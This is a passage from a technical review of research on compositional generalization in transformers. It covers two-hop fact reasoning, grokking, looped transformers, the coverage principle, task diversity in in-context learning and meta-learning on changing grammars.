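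Hiding the intermediate state made a very large difference. Average accuracy on the missing moves was 96% with hidden states and under 1% with visible ones. These averages cover transformers and other sequence models, and three kinds of rule:

- One action reverses another.
- Two actions give the same result in either order.
- One action has the same effect as two others in succession.

The two formats are identical for one-action paths because there is no intermediate state to hide. Lengthening the paths from one action to two raised the transformer's accuracy on the reversal rule by 98 percentage points. Next-state training still failed with larger networks and longer training.

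Detkov and Thomson explain the gain with a linear model. It represents each state $s$ by a vector $x_s$ and each action $a$ by a matrix $M_a$, and a matrix $U$ turns the result into a prediction. For a path with actions $a$ and $b$, compositional training fits $U M_b M_a x_s$ to the final state. Other examples start from the intermediate state $a(s)$ and fit $U M_b x_{a(s)}$ to the same target. This favors solutions in which

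$$M_a x_s = x_{a(s)},$$

so that the result of an action has the same vector as the state it leads to. Paths that go out by $L$ and back by $R$ then give $M_R M_L x_u = x_u$ for many states $u$. If their vectors span the whole space, $M_R M_L$ must be the identity matrix. For a missing move from $s$ to $t$, the model therefore gets

$$M_R x_s = M_R M_L x_t = x_t,$$

which is the right answer. Next-state training never applies two action matrices in a row, so nothing in its loss ties the output of one action to the input of the next.

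The networks did not learn every rule. In worlds where repeating action $A$ three, four or five times always leads back to the start, accuracy on missing moves stayed at chance, even when the training paths were long enough to contain the whole cycle. Training ten times longer did not help.

The cause was the other action in the data, $B$. Only one use of $A$ leaves any given state, and only one enters it. If one of these moves is missing from the data, the network must learn about the states at both ends of it partly from $B$. In these worlds $B$ was an arbitrary reshuffling of the states, and representing it together with $A$ in the linear form above would take over 1,000 dimensions, while the transformers had a width of 64. When Detkov and Thomson replaced $B$ with the identity, the accuracy of transformers trained on four-action paths rose from 0% to 99.3%. Replacing $B$ with an action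 that gives the same result before or after $A$ raised it to 96.2%. Neither replacement reveals the missing moves, so whether a network learned a rule about one action depended on which other action appeared in its training data.

Success also depended on how many steps of inference a missing move required. In worlds where the order of two actions did not matter, transformers trained on two-action paths recovered 95% of the missing moves that followed directly from the training data, but only 49% of those that depended on another missing move. Training on three-action paths raised the second figure by 43 percentage points.

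### Can direct models compute new functions?

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that direct models fail on chains whose overall function is new. Detkov and Thomson's results do not contradict this, because their test uses single actions rather than chains. The network has to supply missing values of actions it has mostly seen.

One of Detkov and Thomson's rules resembles composition equivalence. If action $C$ equals $A$ followed by $B$, a training path through $A$ and $B$ can reveal a missing result of $C$. When they removed these paths, a transformer's accuracy fell from 92% to 50%. Equivalent chains therefore helped considerably, but the transformer could still recover half of the missing moves without them.

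The finding that hiding intermediate states helps is also compatible with the finding that writing them down helps in the bijection tasks. Written steps break a new chain into familiar operations but do not fill gaps in those operations. Hiding the states helped the network fill such gaps, at least in these small worlds, because it had to produce a result from each action that the next could use.

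Ramesh and colleagues' chains of one bijection and one permutation are a real exception to the claim. All 625 pairs compute different functions, since the bijection determines which symbols appear and the permutation determines where they go. A direct model trained on 250 pairs still succeeded on the other 375. Pruthi and colleagues attribute some of the earlier study's partial successes to identity padding and to scores that included training chains, but neither can explain success on all 625 pairs.

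The small transformer that Redhardt and colleagues trained on hyperteacher tasks is another exception, because each new combination of modules defined a different function. Those tasks combine modules by adding their weights, so the network does not have to apply one module to the result of another. The evidence for the claim is strongest for chains like the bijection chains, in which every module changes the same feature of the string and depends on the previous module's output.

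## Facts that must be combined without written steps

Answering a question about two linked facts is another kind of chain. Suppose a model has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Each of these is an atomic fact, which links a subject to an object through a relation. Together they imply a two-hop fact, that Barack's wife was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, because she is the object of the first fact and the subject of the second. In symbols,

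$$(h, r_1, b) \text{ and } (b, r_2, t) \;\Rightarrow\; (h, r_1, r_2, t),$$

where $b$ is the bridge entity. A direct model receives $h$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ and must produce $t$ without writing $b$. Researchers can generate thousands of artificial facts of this kind and decide for each one whether it appears in training alone, as the first step of a chain or as the second.

### Generalization long after memorization

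Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on facts about an artificial world with 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 relations, drawn from a list of 200, that linked it to random other entities. The training set contained all 40,000 of these atomic facts. It also contained some two-hop facts, which chain two atomic facts together, but a random 5% of the atomic facts were isolated, meaning they were never used in the two-hop training facts. One test used new combinations of the other 95%, and another used chains of two isolated facts.

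In one experiment, the training set had 7.2 two-hop facts for every atomic fact that was not isolated. The transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then it had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations. Its accuracy on them kept rising and was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Grokking is the term for such a long delay between memorization and generalization. On chains of two isolated facts, the transformer still failed completely after two million steps.

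A higher ratio of two-hop to atomic facts shortened the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. With a ratio of 18, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the transformer had finished fitting its training data. When Wang and colleagues kept the ratio at 9 and changed the size of the dataset by varying the number of entities, the delay, measured in passes through the training set, stayed about the same.

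Every two-hop fact has exactly one second fact, so a ratio of 9 means that each atomic fact comes second in nine training examples on average. Since every entity had 20 relations, this ratio also means that training covered about 47% of the possible combinations, regardless of the number of entities. The experiment shows that size alone did not matter, but it cannot separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of the share of combinations covered.

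Wang and colleagues do not report a minimum ratio. The lowest they tried for two-hop facts was 5.4. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, cite 3.6 as the minimum, but that was the lowest ratio in a different task, in which the transformer compared two entities.

### Why the ratio matters

The transformer can fit the training data either by memorizing every two-hop answer separately or by looking up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. As with the chains of modules, lookup requires storing many atomic facts twice, in different layers, but this still takes far less storage than memorization. At a ratio of 7.2, memorization requires 313,600 stored facts (40,000 atomic and 273,600 two-hop), while lookup requires at most 80,000.

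Training included weight decay, which continually shrinks the network's weights and so favors solutions that need less storage. Raising the ratio increases the storage that memorization needs but hardly changes what lookup needs. Adding entities at a fixed ratio increases both equally, which would explain why dataset size had so little effect. Stronger weight decay made the transformer generalize sooner, as expected if this explanation is right.

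The need for two copies also explains the failure on isolated facts. Training pushes the upper layers to store a fact only if it comes second in some training example, and an isolated fact never does.

The comparison task avoids this problem. To say which of two people is older, the transformer can look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compare them in its upper layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. Wang and colleagues found that the transformer could not use isolated facts as the second step of a chain, but it did learn to use them to compare entities correctly, again after a long delay.

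### Which of the two facts is isolated

When a model fails to chain two isolated facts, the test does not show which fact caused the failure. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, therefore added tests in which only one fact is isolated. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same four tests in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. In their labels, "I" means a fact that appears in two-hop training examples and "O" means an isolated one.

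| Test | First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | In two-hop examples | In two-hop examples | Success after a delay |
| OI | Isolated | In two-hop examples | Success after a longer delay |
| IO | In two-hop examples | Isolated | Failure |
| OO | Isolated | Isolated | Failure |

The results depend on the second fact. Both studies used the same number of entities and relations as Wang and colleagues and a ratio of 7.2, so they confirm the pattern in only one synthetic setting. Ye and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much larger transformer, succeeded on the II and OI tests, though its OI accuracy fluctuated widely.

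A further experiment showed that a fact must appear in the right position in training. Ye and colleagues removed every training example in which certain facts came second, but kept examples in which they came first. The transformer then failed on new questions that needed these facts second, while its performance on other questions did not change. Among the facts that did come second in training, it learned to use the more frequent ones sooner.

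A transformer trained only on two-hop facts, without the atomic facts, still learned to handle new combinations in the II test, but it took longer. The OI test was more demanding. In a separate comparison, the transformer passed it when 20% of the atomic facts were isolated, but not when 50% or 70% were.

The same limit appeared in chains of three facts. The transformer could handle an isolated fact in the first position, but not in the second or third.

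### What happens inside the network

These transformers process text from left to right, so the vector at the position of $r_1$ depends only on $h$ and $r_1$. It is the same for the atomic question "Barack's wife" as for the two-hop question "Barack's wife's birth year". Training on atomic facts therefore directly shapes the vector that a two-hop question uses for its bridge entity, which could allow the model to use a fact it has seen only in isolation as the first hop.

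Ye and colleagues tested whether this vector stands for the bridge entity by copying it from one question into another. If the vector from "Barack's wife's birth year" replaces the one in "Lisa's boss's employer", the answer should become Michelle's employer. This worked mainly in the middle layers, and almost never before the transformer began to generalize.

Yet the bridge entity was already present in the vector at that early stage. A standard method for translating internal vectors into words recovered it in 92.1% of cases for facts used in two-hop examples. Being able to read the bridge entity from the vector is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it to find the answer.

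The network represented each entity more consistently as training went on. Vectors for Michelle from different questions became more similar, first for facts that appeared in two-hop examples and later for isolated ones. Accuracy on the II and OI tests rose in the same order. Zhang and colleagues also replaced a bridge vector with one for the same entity from a different atomic fact. As training continued, the transformer gave the right answer more often despite the replacement, and this improvement also came later for isolated facts.

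Consistent bridge vectors do not help if the upper layers lack the second fact. To study those layers, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the vector in the last layer from the one in layer 5 using a single matrix. The prediction was almost perfect for atomic questions, because the lower layers had already found the answer and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output. The prediction was much worse for two-hop questions, which suggests that the upper layers were doing a more complicated computation, one that training on isolated facts does not teach them.

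A second experiment supports the explanation more directly than the poor fit, which does not show what the upper layers compute. Zhang and colleagues continued training only layer 5 and above of a trained transformer. They gave these layers the isolated facts as internal vectors instead of words, without any new two-hop examples. Accuracy on the IO and OO tests rose substantially.

### Sharing layers between the two steps

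A simpler repair lets both steps use the same stored facts. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, creating a looped transformer that passes the input through the same layers twice. They tested GPT-2-like and Llama-like designs on artificial facts and on natural-language questions derived from the knowledge base Wikidata5M.

| Looped transformer | II | OI | IO | OO |
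|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, artificial facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama design, artificial facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 design, Wikidata5M | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama design, Wikidata5M | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Sharing the weights also changed how the network represented the bridge entity. In the looped transformer, the bridge vector at the start of the second pass was similar to the vector the network produces when it reads the entity's name (a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction). In the standard transformer, the similarity was about zero. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that the same kind of sharing let a transformer chain isolated facts, although it learned these chains much more slowly than other combinations.

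The looped transformer needed no additional data, so the original training set already contained enough information for a network that can reuse a fact in either position. This resembles the result for the SCAN network with a built-in list of verbs. A standard transformer needs training examples with each fact in the second position because nothing in its architecture makes a fact learned in one position available in the other.

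### Measuring how many copies a transformer stores

In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) looked for the second copy by measuring how much information transformers store. They trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions about up to 250,000 fictional people. The method relies on an earlier finding that a fully trained transformer can store about 2 bits of facts per parameter.

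A network could answer two-hop questions in three ways, which need very different amounts of storage. The figures below are for 10,000 people with 17 relations each and exclude the storage needed for names.

| Method | Storage needed | When a new question can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A separate answer for each question | 38 million bits | Never |
| Two copies of the facts | 4.5 million bits | Each fact has appeared in its position in the chain |
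| One reusable copy | 2.3 million bits | Each fact has appeared anywhere |

Of the three methods, the one that assumed two stored copies of the facts came closest to the expected 2 bits per parameter. When the transformers wrote out the bridge entity, the results were closer to those for a single copy, which would be expected if both steps use the same stored facts.

Johnston and colleagues also ran seven tests that withheld different things from the two-hop training questions, while keeping all the facts as one-hop questions. They withheld items such as particular people, relations or facts in either position, or complete questions. They report that all seven results were consistent with two copies.

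This conclusion is stricter about the first position than the findings of Ye et al. and Zhang et al., whose transformers eventually handled isolated first facts. That ability appeared late and depended on the share of isolated facts, so differences in training might explain the disagreement. All three studies agree about the second position.

The storage estimate is rough. On one-hop questions, the transformers stored about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 2, and the researchers could not recover the bridge entity from the networks' internal vectors. But the gap between 1.6 and 2 is smaller than the difference between storing the facts once and storing them twice.

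### Adding examples to real facts

If the ratio of two-hop to atomic facts controls how quickly a transformer generalizes, adding two-hop examples should help with real facts too. Abramov and colleagues tried this with 2WikiMultiHopQA, a Wikipedia-based question set where the ratio is only about 0.5. They used a language model to generate more facts and questions, some of them false. For questions that chain facts, they expanded 200 atomic and 100 two-hop facts to 800 and 5,000, a ratio of 6.25. For comparison questions, they raised the ratio to 8.

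They then trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch for up to 300,000 steps. The table shows its accuracy when the facts were written in a short, structured form. The last two columns give results for isolated facts, which appear in training but never in a training question that combines facts.

| Type of question | New combinations, expanded data | Isolated facts, original data | Isolated facts, expanded data |
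|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100% | 59% | 96% |
| Chain | 93% | 3% | 7% |

The results match those from the artificial world. With more examples, the model could use isolated facts in comparisons but could hardly use them in chains. A higher ratio gives the model more practice with facts that already appear in two-hop examples, but it does not put isolated facts in the second position.

The success on comparisons also has limits. The added questions were about whether two places are in the same country, and most of the training data was synthetic. With full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of short facts, the transformer learned more slowly and improved less on isolated facts. The figures come from the best of three runs, though Abramov and colleagues say the runs differed by only one or two percentage points.

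### Longer chains

Each additional fact in a chain multiplies the number of possible questions. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how this affects the amount of training data needed. Their questions chained two, three or four facts, as in "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" The training set always included every atomic fact. The main experiments used a 12-layer transformer with the smallest GPT-2 architecture.

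The table gives the smallest tested training set that produced at least 80% accuracy on new questions. The larger world has 500 people and 20 relations, and the smaller one has 250 people and 10 relations. In both, the questions start from a fifth of the people.

| World | Facts in chain | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
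| Larger | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Larger | 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |
| Smaller | 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| Smaller | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| Smaller | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 16% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In the larger world, it rose tenfold with each additional fact. Accuracy on four-fact questions jumped from 6.3% with one million training questions to 100% with two million. The evidence for exponential growth comes from just three chain lengths, and the researchers did not try smaller training sets for two facts. As chains got longer, the transformer needed to train on a smaller share of the possible questions, so it was generalizing to a growing majority that it had not seen.

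The number of relation combinations, not the number of facts in each chain, caused the growth in required training data. When every four-fact question used the same first and second relations, 20,000 training questions were enough. The requirement rose quickly as the number of possible relations in those two positions increased. Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 770 million parameters, needed about as much data as the small one, and starting from a pretrained GPT-2 did not remove the growth.

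Longer chains also needed more layers. In a preliminary test on the smaller world, Yao and colleagues varied the number of layers but kept the amount of data fixed at what had been enough for 12 layers.

| Facts in chain | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Experiments on the 12-layer network's internal vectors suggest that the transformer looked up the facts one after another, so a longer chain needed more layers. Changing the information about the first bridge entity affected the answer mainly in the first layer, while later bridge entities mattered in progressively deeper layers.

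Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on depth. For a chain of $k$ facts, there are sets of relations for which a transformer needs

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers, where $p$ is the number of bits in each internal number, $d$ is the width of the network and $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof uses the fact that the relations come before the name in the question. The network must therefore summarize the relations before it knows whom they apply to, and the later tokens can receive at most $4LpdH$ bits of that summary. Chains of $k$ relations can define at least $1.5^k$ different functions, which takes more than $k/2$ bits to distinguish.

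The theorem assumes that attention does not depend on the person named in the question, and that there are at least $k+2$ entities. With the width and number of heads of the smallest GPT-2 and 16-bit numbers, $8pdH$ is about 1.2 million, so the bound requires a second layer only when the chain has more than about 1.2 million facts. In principle, the theorem supports the claim that the number of layers needed grows linearly with the number of facts, but the evidence that four facts need more layers than two comes from the experiments.

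Training on short chains first greatly reduced the data needed. When training began with two-fact questions and then added three-fact and four-fact ones, the transformer solved the four-fact task in the larger world with 100,000 four-fact questions instead of two million. Even with the 132,000 shorter questions included, the total was less than an eighth of two million. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped only modestly.

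Yao and colleagues found that the curriculum let the network build the lookup of later facts on a lookup it had already learned. But longer chains still needed more training data, with 40,000 three-fact questions for three-fact chains and 100,000 four-fact questions for four-fact chains.

### The coverage principle

These experiments show how much training transformers need on particular facts and combinations. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to calculate which new combinations a training set supports. The idea is called the coverage principle, after the title of an earlier version of the paper, *The Coverage Principle*.

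Some parts of an input are interchangeable. For example, "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" both refer to Michelle, so replacing one with the other should never change the answer. A learner can infer this equivalence from examples. Suppose the training set contains only the three questions marked "training" below.

| | Birth year | Birthplace | Brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack's wife | 1964 (training) | Chicago (training) | Outside coverage |
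| Malia's mother | 1964 (training) | Inside coverage | Outside coverage |

"Malia's mother" and "Barack's wife" give the same answer in the only context they share, "birth year". If the learner treats them as interchangeable, it can replace the first with the second in the question about birthplace and answer "Chicago". No such replacement turns the questions about Michelle's brother into a training example, so the training set does not determine their answers.

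Matching outputs in one shared context are weak evidence that two fragments are equivalent, since two different people can be born in the same year. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally $k$-equivalent if the training set shows them in at least $k$ shared contexts and the outputs match in every one. They then define a substitution graph whose nodes are all possible inputs, with a link between two inputs if they differ only in fragments that are functionally $k$-equivalent. The $k$-coverage of a training set is the set of all inputs that can be reached from a training example by following these links.

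Under the coverage principle, if a learner generalizes only by swapping equivalent fragments ("pattern matching"), the training data do not constrain its answers to inputs outside coverage. Coverage depends only on the data, not on the network.

To test it, Chang and colleagues trained transformers on functions of the form

$$t = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are random tables. Randomness removes regularities that could help a network in other ways. With 50 possible tokens, 5,000 examples were enough to put every test input that used familiar table entries inside 1-coverage. The transformer needed about 20,000 for complete success. With 10,000 examples, it learned test inputs sooner if they remained inside coverage at higher values of $k$, while accuracy outside coverage stayed at chance throughout training.

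### How much data coverage requires

For a learner that generalizes exactly within $k$-coverage, Chang and colleagues proved how the amount of data must grow with the number of possible tokens $n$. If the examples are sampled uniformly, complete success on new combinations of familiar table entries takes about

$$N \approx n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for $k = 1$, 2.25 for $k = 2$, and approaches 2.5 as $k$ grows. The requirement is therefore at least quadratic. The measured exponent for the main transformer was 2.26, which means that doubling the number of tokens multiplied the required data by about 4.8. It was 2.58 for chains with three tables, or 1.76 if the transformer also wrote the intermediate results.

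Larger networks did not reduce this growth. The exponent was 2.13 for a transformer with 68 million parameters and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. Mamba, a different type of network, had an exponent of 2.00.

This growth is roughly consistent with the finding that dataset size hardly matters at a fixed ratio of two-hop to atomic facts, because the number of table entries, which play the role of atomic facts in these tasks, grows as $n^2$. An exponent of 2.26 means that the number of examples per entry grows only as $n^{0.26}$. With 50 tokens, 20,000 examples amount to about 11 for each of the 1,750 entries of $f_1$ used in training, which is within the range of ratios that Wang and colleagues tried. Both studies therefore suggest that what matters is the number of composed examples per fact.

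### When the principle applies

The boundary holds only if pattern matching is the sole mechanism. Chang and colleagues name two others. A network can exploit a general property of a function, such as the fact that the order of two numbers does not affect their sum. It can also reuse one operation in several positions, which was impossible in their experiments because $f_1$ and $f_2$ were different random tables.

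A network that has learned an ordinary atomic fact, such as "Michelle's brother is Craig", could use it as the second step of a chain even if no two-hop example contains it. Zhang and colleagues' looped transformers did this in most cases, but standard transformers did not. The coverage principle predicts this failure for a learner limited to pattern matching.

They succeed with isolated first facts, which fall outside the coverage calculated from two-hop examples alone. The atomic facts may supply the missing evidence, because they show that "Malia's mother" and "Barack's wife" have the same answer. Chang and colleagues did not include atomic facts in their training sets, so their experiments do not test this.

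### When one input matters twice

Pattern matching has particular trouble when one input affects the output by more than one path. Suppose that a product and a customer determine a price, and that the price, the destination and the customer's membership status determine the delivery charge. The customer then affects the charge through both the price and the membership status. Two combinations of product and customer can have the same price but different delivery charges, so the learner cannot treat them as interchangeable. It can swap only products that have the same price for the same customer, and must gather evidence for each customer separately.

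Chang and colleagues tested this structure by making $x_2$ an input to both $f_1$ and $f_2$. With 50 tokens, the transformer failed to generalize fully even after training on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations of familiar entries. A transformer with 1.5 billion parameters did not do much better. After 36,000 passes through the data, the original network reached 96%, but it still had no common representation for inputs with the same intermediate result. The internal vectors for these inputs formed groups only when the inputs also shared $x_2$.

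Having the network write the intermediate result improved accuracy but did not solve the problem, even though the same training conditions gave perfect results on the simpler chain. The network's vectors for the intermediate result still partly depended on $x_2$. Chang and colleagues suggest that this could contribute to language models' difficulties with planning, where one variable often affects several later steps, but they did not test this on planning tasks.

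## How many tasks are sampled when the prompt defines the task

A language model can often infer a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. For example, after "cat → chat, dog → chien, house →", it will probably write "maison", although the prompt never mentions French. In most of the experiments described so far, the input instead named the operations or relations to apply.

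To train a network for in-context learning, researchers usually draw a task at random and write out several examples of it as one training sequence. The next sequence can come from a different task, so the training distribution covers tasks as well as inputs. If the tasks share constituents, handling a new task can require compositional generalization. Task diversity, the number of distinct tasks sampled during training, corresponds to the number of training tasks for Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons, which mostly received a direct description of each task.

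### A threshold in task diversity

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that the number of different tasks in training can change which method a transformer learns. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The transformer saw up to 16 examples of inputs $x$ with outputs $w \cdot x$ plus noise, and had to predict the next output. It could memorize the training lists and check which one fitted the examples, or it could use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates $w$ from the examples even if that list wasn't in training.

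With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if it had memorized the lists, and it did poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. Training on more examples of the same tasks moved the transformer further from ridge regression when the number of tasks was below a threshold, somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer when it was above. The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of the lists doubled.

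Later work complicates the idea of a single threshold. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) found that the range of the tasks matters as well as their number. Its training tasks came from a cap on a sphere, and transformers generalized to the opposite side once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its center, regardless of dimension. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) separates two thresholds. One arises because greater diversity slows memorization but hardly affects how fast the general method develops, and the other probably reflects how many tasks the network can store. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), training on diverse tasks let models generalize to regions of the task space that had zero probability in training.

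These regression tasks vary continuously and have no separate constituents, so they do not directly test compositional generalization. The tasks in *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) test it more directly. Each task is a pair $(a, b)$ that defines the function $ax + by$ in modular arithmetic. A GPT-style transformer could handle unseen pairs once it had trained on enough others, but deeper transformers lost this ability if training continued too long.

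Ordinary text is not sorted into tasks, so Chan, Santoro and colleagues looked for properties of ordinary data that encourage in-context learning (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2022). Their transformer was given eight labeled handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. It learned new characters from context better when the same characters clustered within a sequence, when training included many rare characters, and when a character's label could change between sequences. The same conditions made it worse at memorizing fixed labels. It could do both only when the characters' frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of about 1, another case in which uneven sampling helped.

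### Learning $D^T$ tasks from about $D$ of them

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, calculated how many training tasks are enough when the tasks do have constituents. A task consists of $T$ steps, with $D$ possible operations at each, so there are $D^T$ tasks. The output of step $t$ follows the distribution

$$y_t \sim P_{\theta_t}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

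where $x$ is the input and $\theta_t$ is the operation chosen for that step. The prompt shows the output of every step for several inputs, but does not name the operations.

With $D = 10$ and $T = 3$, there are 1,000 tasks but only 30 pairs of a step and an operation. A learner that knows all 30 can identify any task by checking which operations fit the examples in the prompt. The theorem says that the number of training tasks needs to grow only about as fast as $D \ln D$, which is about 23 here. That figure leaves out constants and other logarithmic factors. The full condition is

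$$n \ge D\ln(100\,DT) = 10 \ln 3000 \approx 80,$$

so 81 tasks drawn uniformly at random are enough.

The proof counts missing operations. A random set of $n$ tasks lacks a particular operation at a particular step with probability $(1 - 1/D)^n$. The chance that it lacks any of the $DT$ pairs is therefore at most

$$DT\left(1 - \frac{1}{D}\right)^n < DT\,e^{-n/D},$$

and the right-hand side equals 1% when $n = D\ln(100\,DT)$. With only 23 random tasks, between two and three of the 30 pairs would be missing on average. Ten well-chosen tasks would cover them all, for example by using operation 1 at every step, then operation 2 at every step, and so on.

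Those ten tasks have compositional support but not connected support, since no two of them share an operation at the same step. In the additive grid, such a gap left the answers undetermined. Here the learner sees the output of every step, so it can identify each operation separately. The theorem also makes these assumptions:

- The learner chooses from a finite list of candidate operations at each step.
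- A wrong candidate gives a different distribution of outputs from the true operation, whatever the earlier operations were.
- Any two of the $D$ true operations differ by at least a fixed amount $c$, measured by total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event).
- The number of examples per training task grows without limit, and the prompt for a new task contains at least $2\ln(100\,Tn)/c^2$ examples.

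The learner then identifies a new task with at least 98% probability. Much of this success comes from the second assumption, which excludes any candidate that matches the true operation after some first steps but not others. A network that memorized combinations would behave this way. The proof also constructs its own learner, so it doesn't show that training a transformer would produce such a learner.

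### Parity with and without written steps

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested transformers on parity tasks. Each task has a secret set of positions in a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones. If the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4, the string 11010 has the answer 1, because those positions contain three ones. A step-by-step model writes the running parity after each secret position, which gives 1, 0, 1.

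With written steps, each step adds one of $d$ positions, so $D = d$ and $T$ is the number of secret positions. Without written steps, a single step has a separate option for every secret set, so $D$ is the total number of tasks and the theorem does not guarantee any reduction in the number of tasks sampled.

The transformers had three layers with one attention head each. With ten bits and two secret positions, there are 45 tasks. Direct models did only slightly better than chance on unseen tasks, however many tasks they trained on, while step-by-step models became nearly perfect. But direct models also did poorly on new strings from their own training tasks as the number of tasks grew, so their failure on unseen tasks is weak evidence of a specific problem with new combinations.

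With 15 bits, the number of possible tasks rises from 455 for three secret positions to 6,435 for seven. About 122 training tasks were enough for step-by-step models to exceed 95% accuracy on unseen tasks, and this number barely changed with the number of secret positions. The theorem's condition gives similar numbers, between 126 and 139. A linear classifier predicted the secret position for each step from the network's internal vectors with 91–100% accuracy, which suggests that the transformer inferred each operation before applying it.

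The choice of training tasks mattered more than their number. With ten bits and three secret positions in increasing order, there are 120 tasks. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared two gaps:

| Tasks missing from training | Number missing | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|
| All with 5 as the second secret position | 20 | 45.6% |
| All with both 4 and 6 as secret positions | 8 | 96.2% |

A network trained without the pair still sees every position at every step where it can occur. But a network trained without 5 as the second position never sees 5 at that step, although it sees 5 first and third in other tasks. That network did no better than guessing on the omitted tasks, even though it trained on all 100 others. Ramesh and colleagues' transformers had the same difficulty with modules in unfamiliar positions, as did the standard transformers that had never seen a fact used as the second step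 of a chain.

### Arithmetic and translation

The arithmetic tasks also start from a string of bits, but the hidden rule is a sequence of additions and multiplications. For example, a task with four bits might be $((b_1 + b_2) \times b_3) + b_4$. There are two choices at each step, so 25 steps give more than 33 million tasks. A step-by-step model trained on a few hundred of them generalized to the rest. The number of training tasks needed grew slowly with the number of steps, as the theorem predicts, but was much larger than the 18 or so that the theorem's ideal learner would need.

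In the translation tasks, the transformer passed a word through a chain of languages, such as "cat" → "chat" → "Katze" → "chat". Again, a few hundred training tasks were enough to generalize to about a million possible ones. But the number needed grew linearly with the length of the chain rather than logarithmically. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that this is because errors accumulate over the steps. These tasks were also easier to infer, because the examples named the language of each word and the vocabulary covered only 12 meanings.

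### Training on a stream of changing grammars

SCAN gives every word one fixed meaning. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) instead trained a transformer on 100,000 small tasks, called episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. Four words in each grammar stood for colors and three for functions. In one grammar, "dax" means RED, "wif" means GREEN, and "fep" means that the color before it appears three times. The transformer had to use study examples such as "dax fep" → RED RED RED to translate "wif fep" as GREEN GREEN GREEN.

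The network was a standard encoder-decoder transformer with 1.4 million parameters. Lake and Baroni compared it with 25 people on a grammar held out of training, including versions with different words or colors. People answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and the transformer 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled from its output probabilities. The best of ten training runs scored 100% when the transformer always gave its most probable answer. The close match was partly by design, because Lake and Baroni had replaced some correct training answers with typical human errors, at roughly the human rate.

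They also adapted the method to SCAN and COGS by reassigning the meanings of words of the same type in each episode. The table shows accuracy for the same transformer architecture with and without this training.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training on episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, composed uses of "jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9% | Over 99.9% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0% | 99.9% |
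| COGS, lexical generalization | 93.9% | 99.1% |

Changing the meanings made memorization much less useful. If "jump" means JUMP in one episode and WALK in another, the network has to get its meaning from the study examples and then combine it with other words. Every episode trains this skill, whereas the original SCAN training set never requires it for "jump". The researchers had to know which words belonged to the same type to shuffle their meanings. The specialized SCAN network described earlier had similar information built in as a list of verbs, but in this case the training data supplied it.

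The method did not help with new structures. Accuracy was 0% on SCAN's longer action sequences and on the three structural tests in COGS, for which the episodes provided no comparable practice.

### Whether the episodes build in the answer

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that this training supplies the behavior it is supposed to explain. They point out that the transformer was trained on the same type of task and grammar it was tested on, while the human participants had no such training. They also argue that correct behavior alone would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic.

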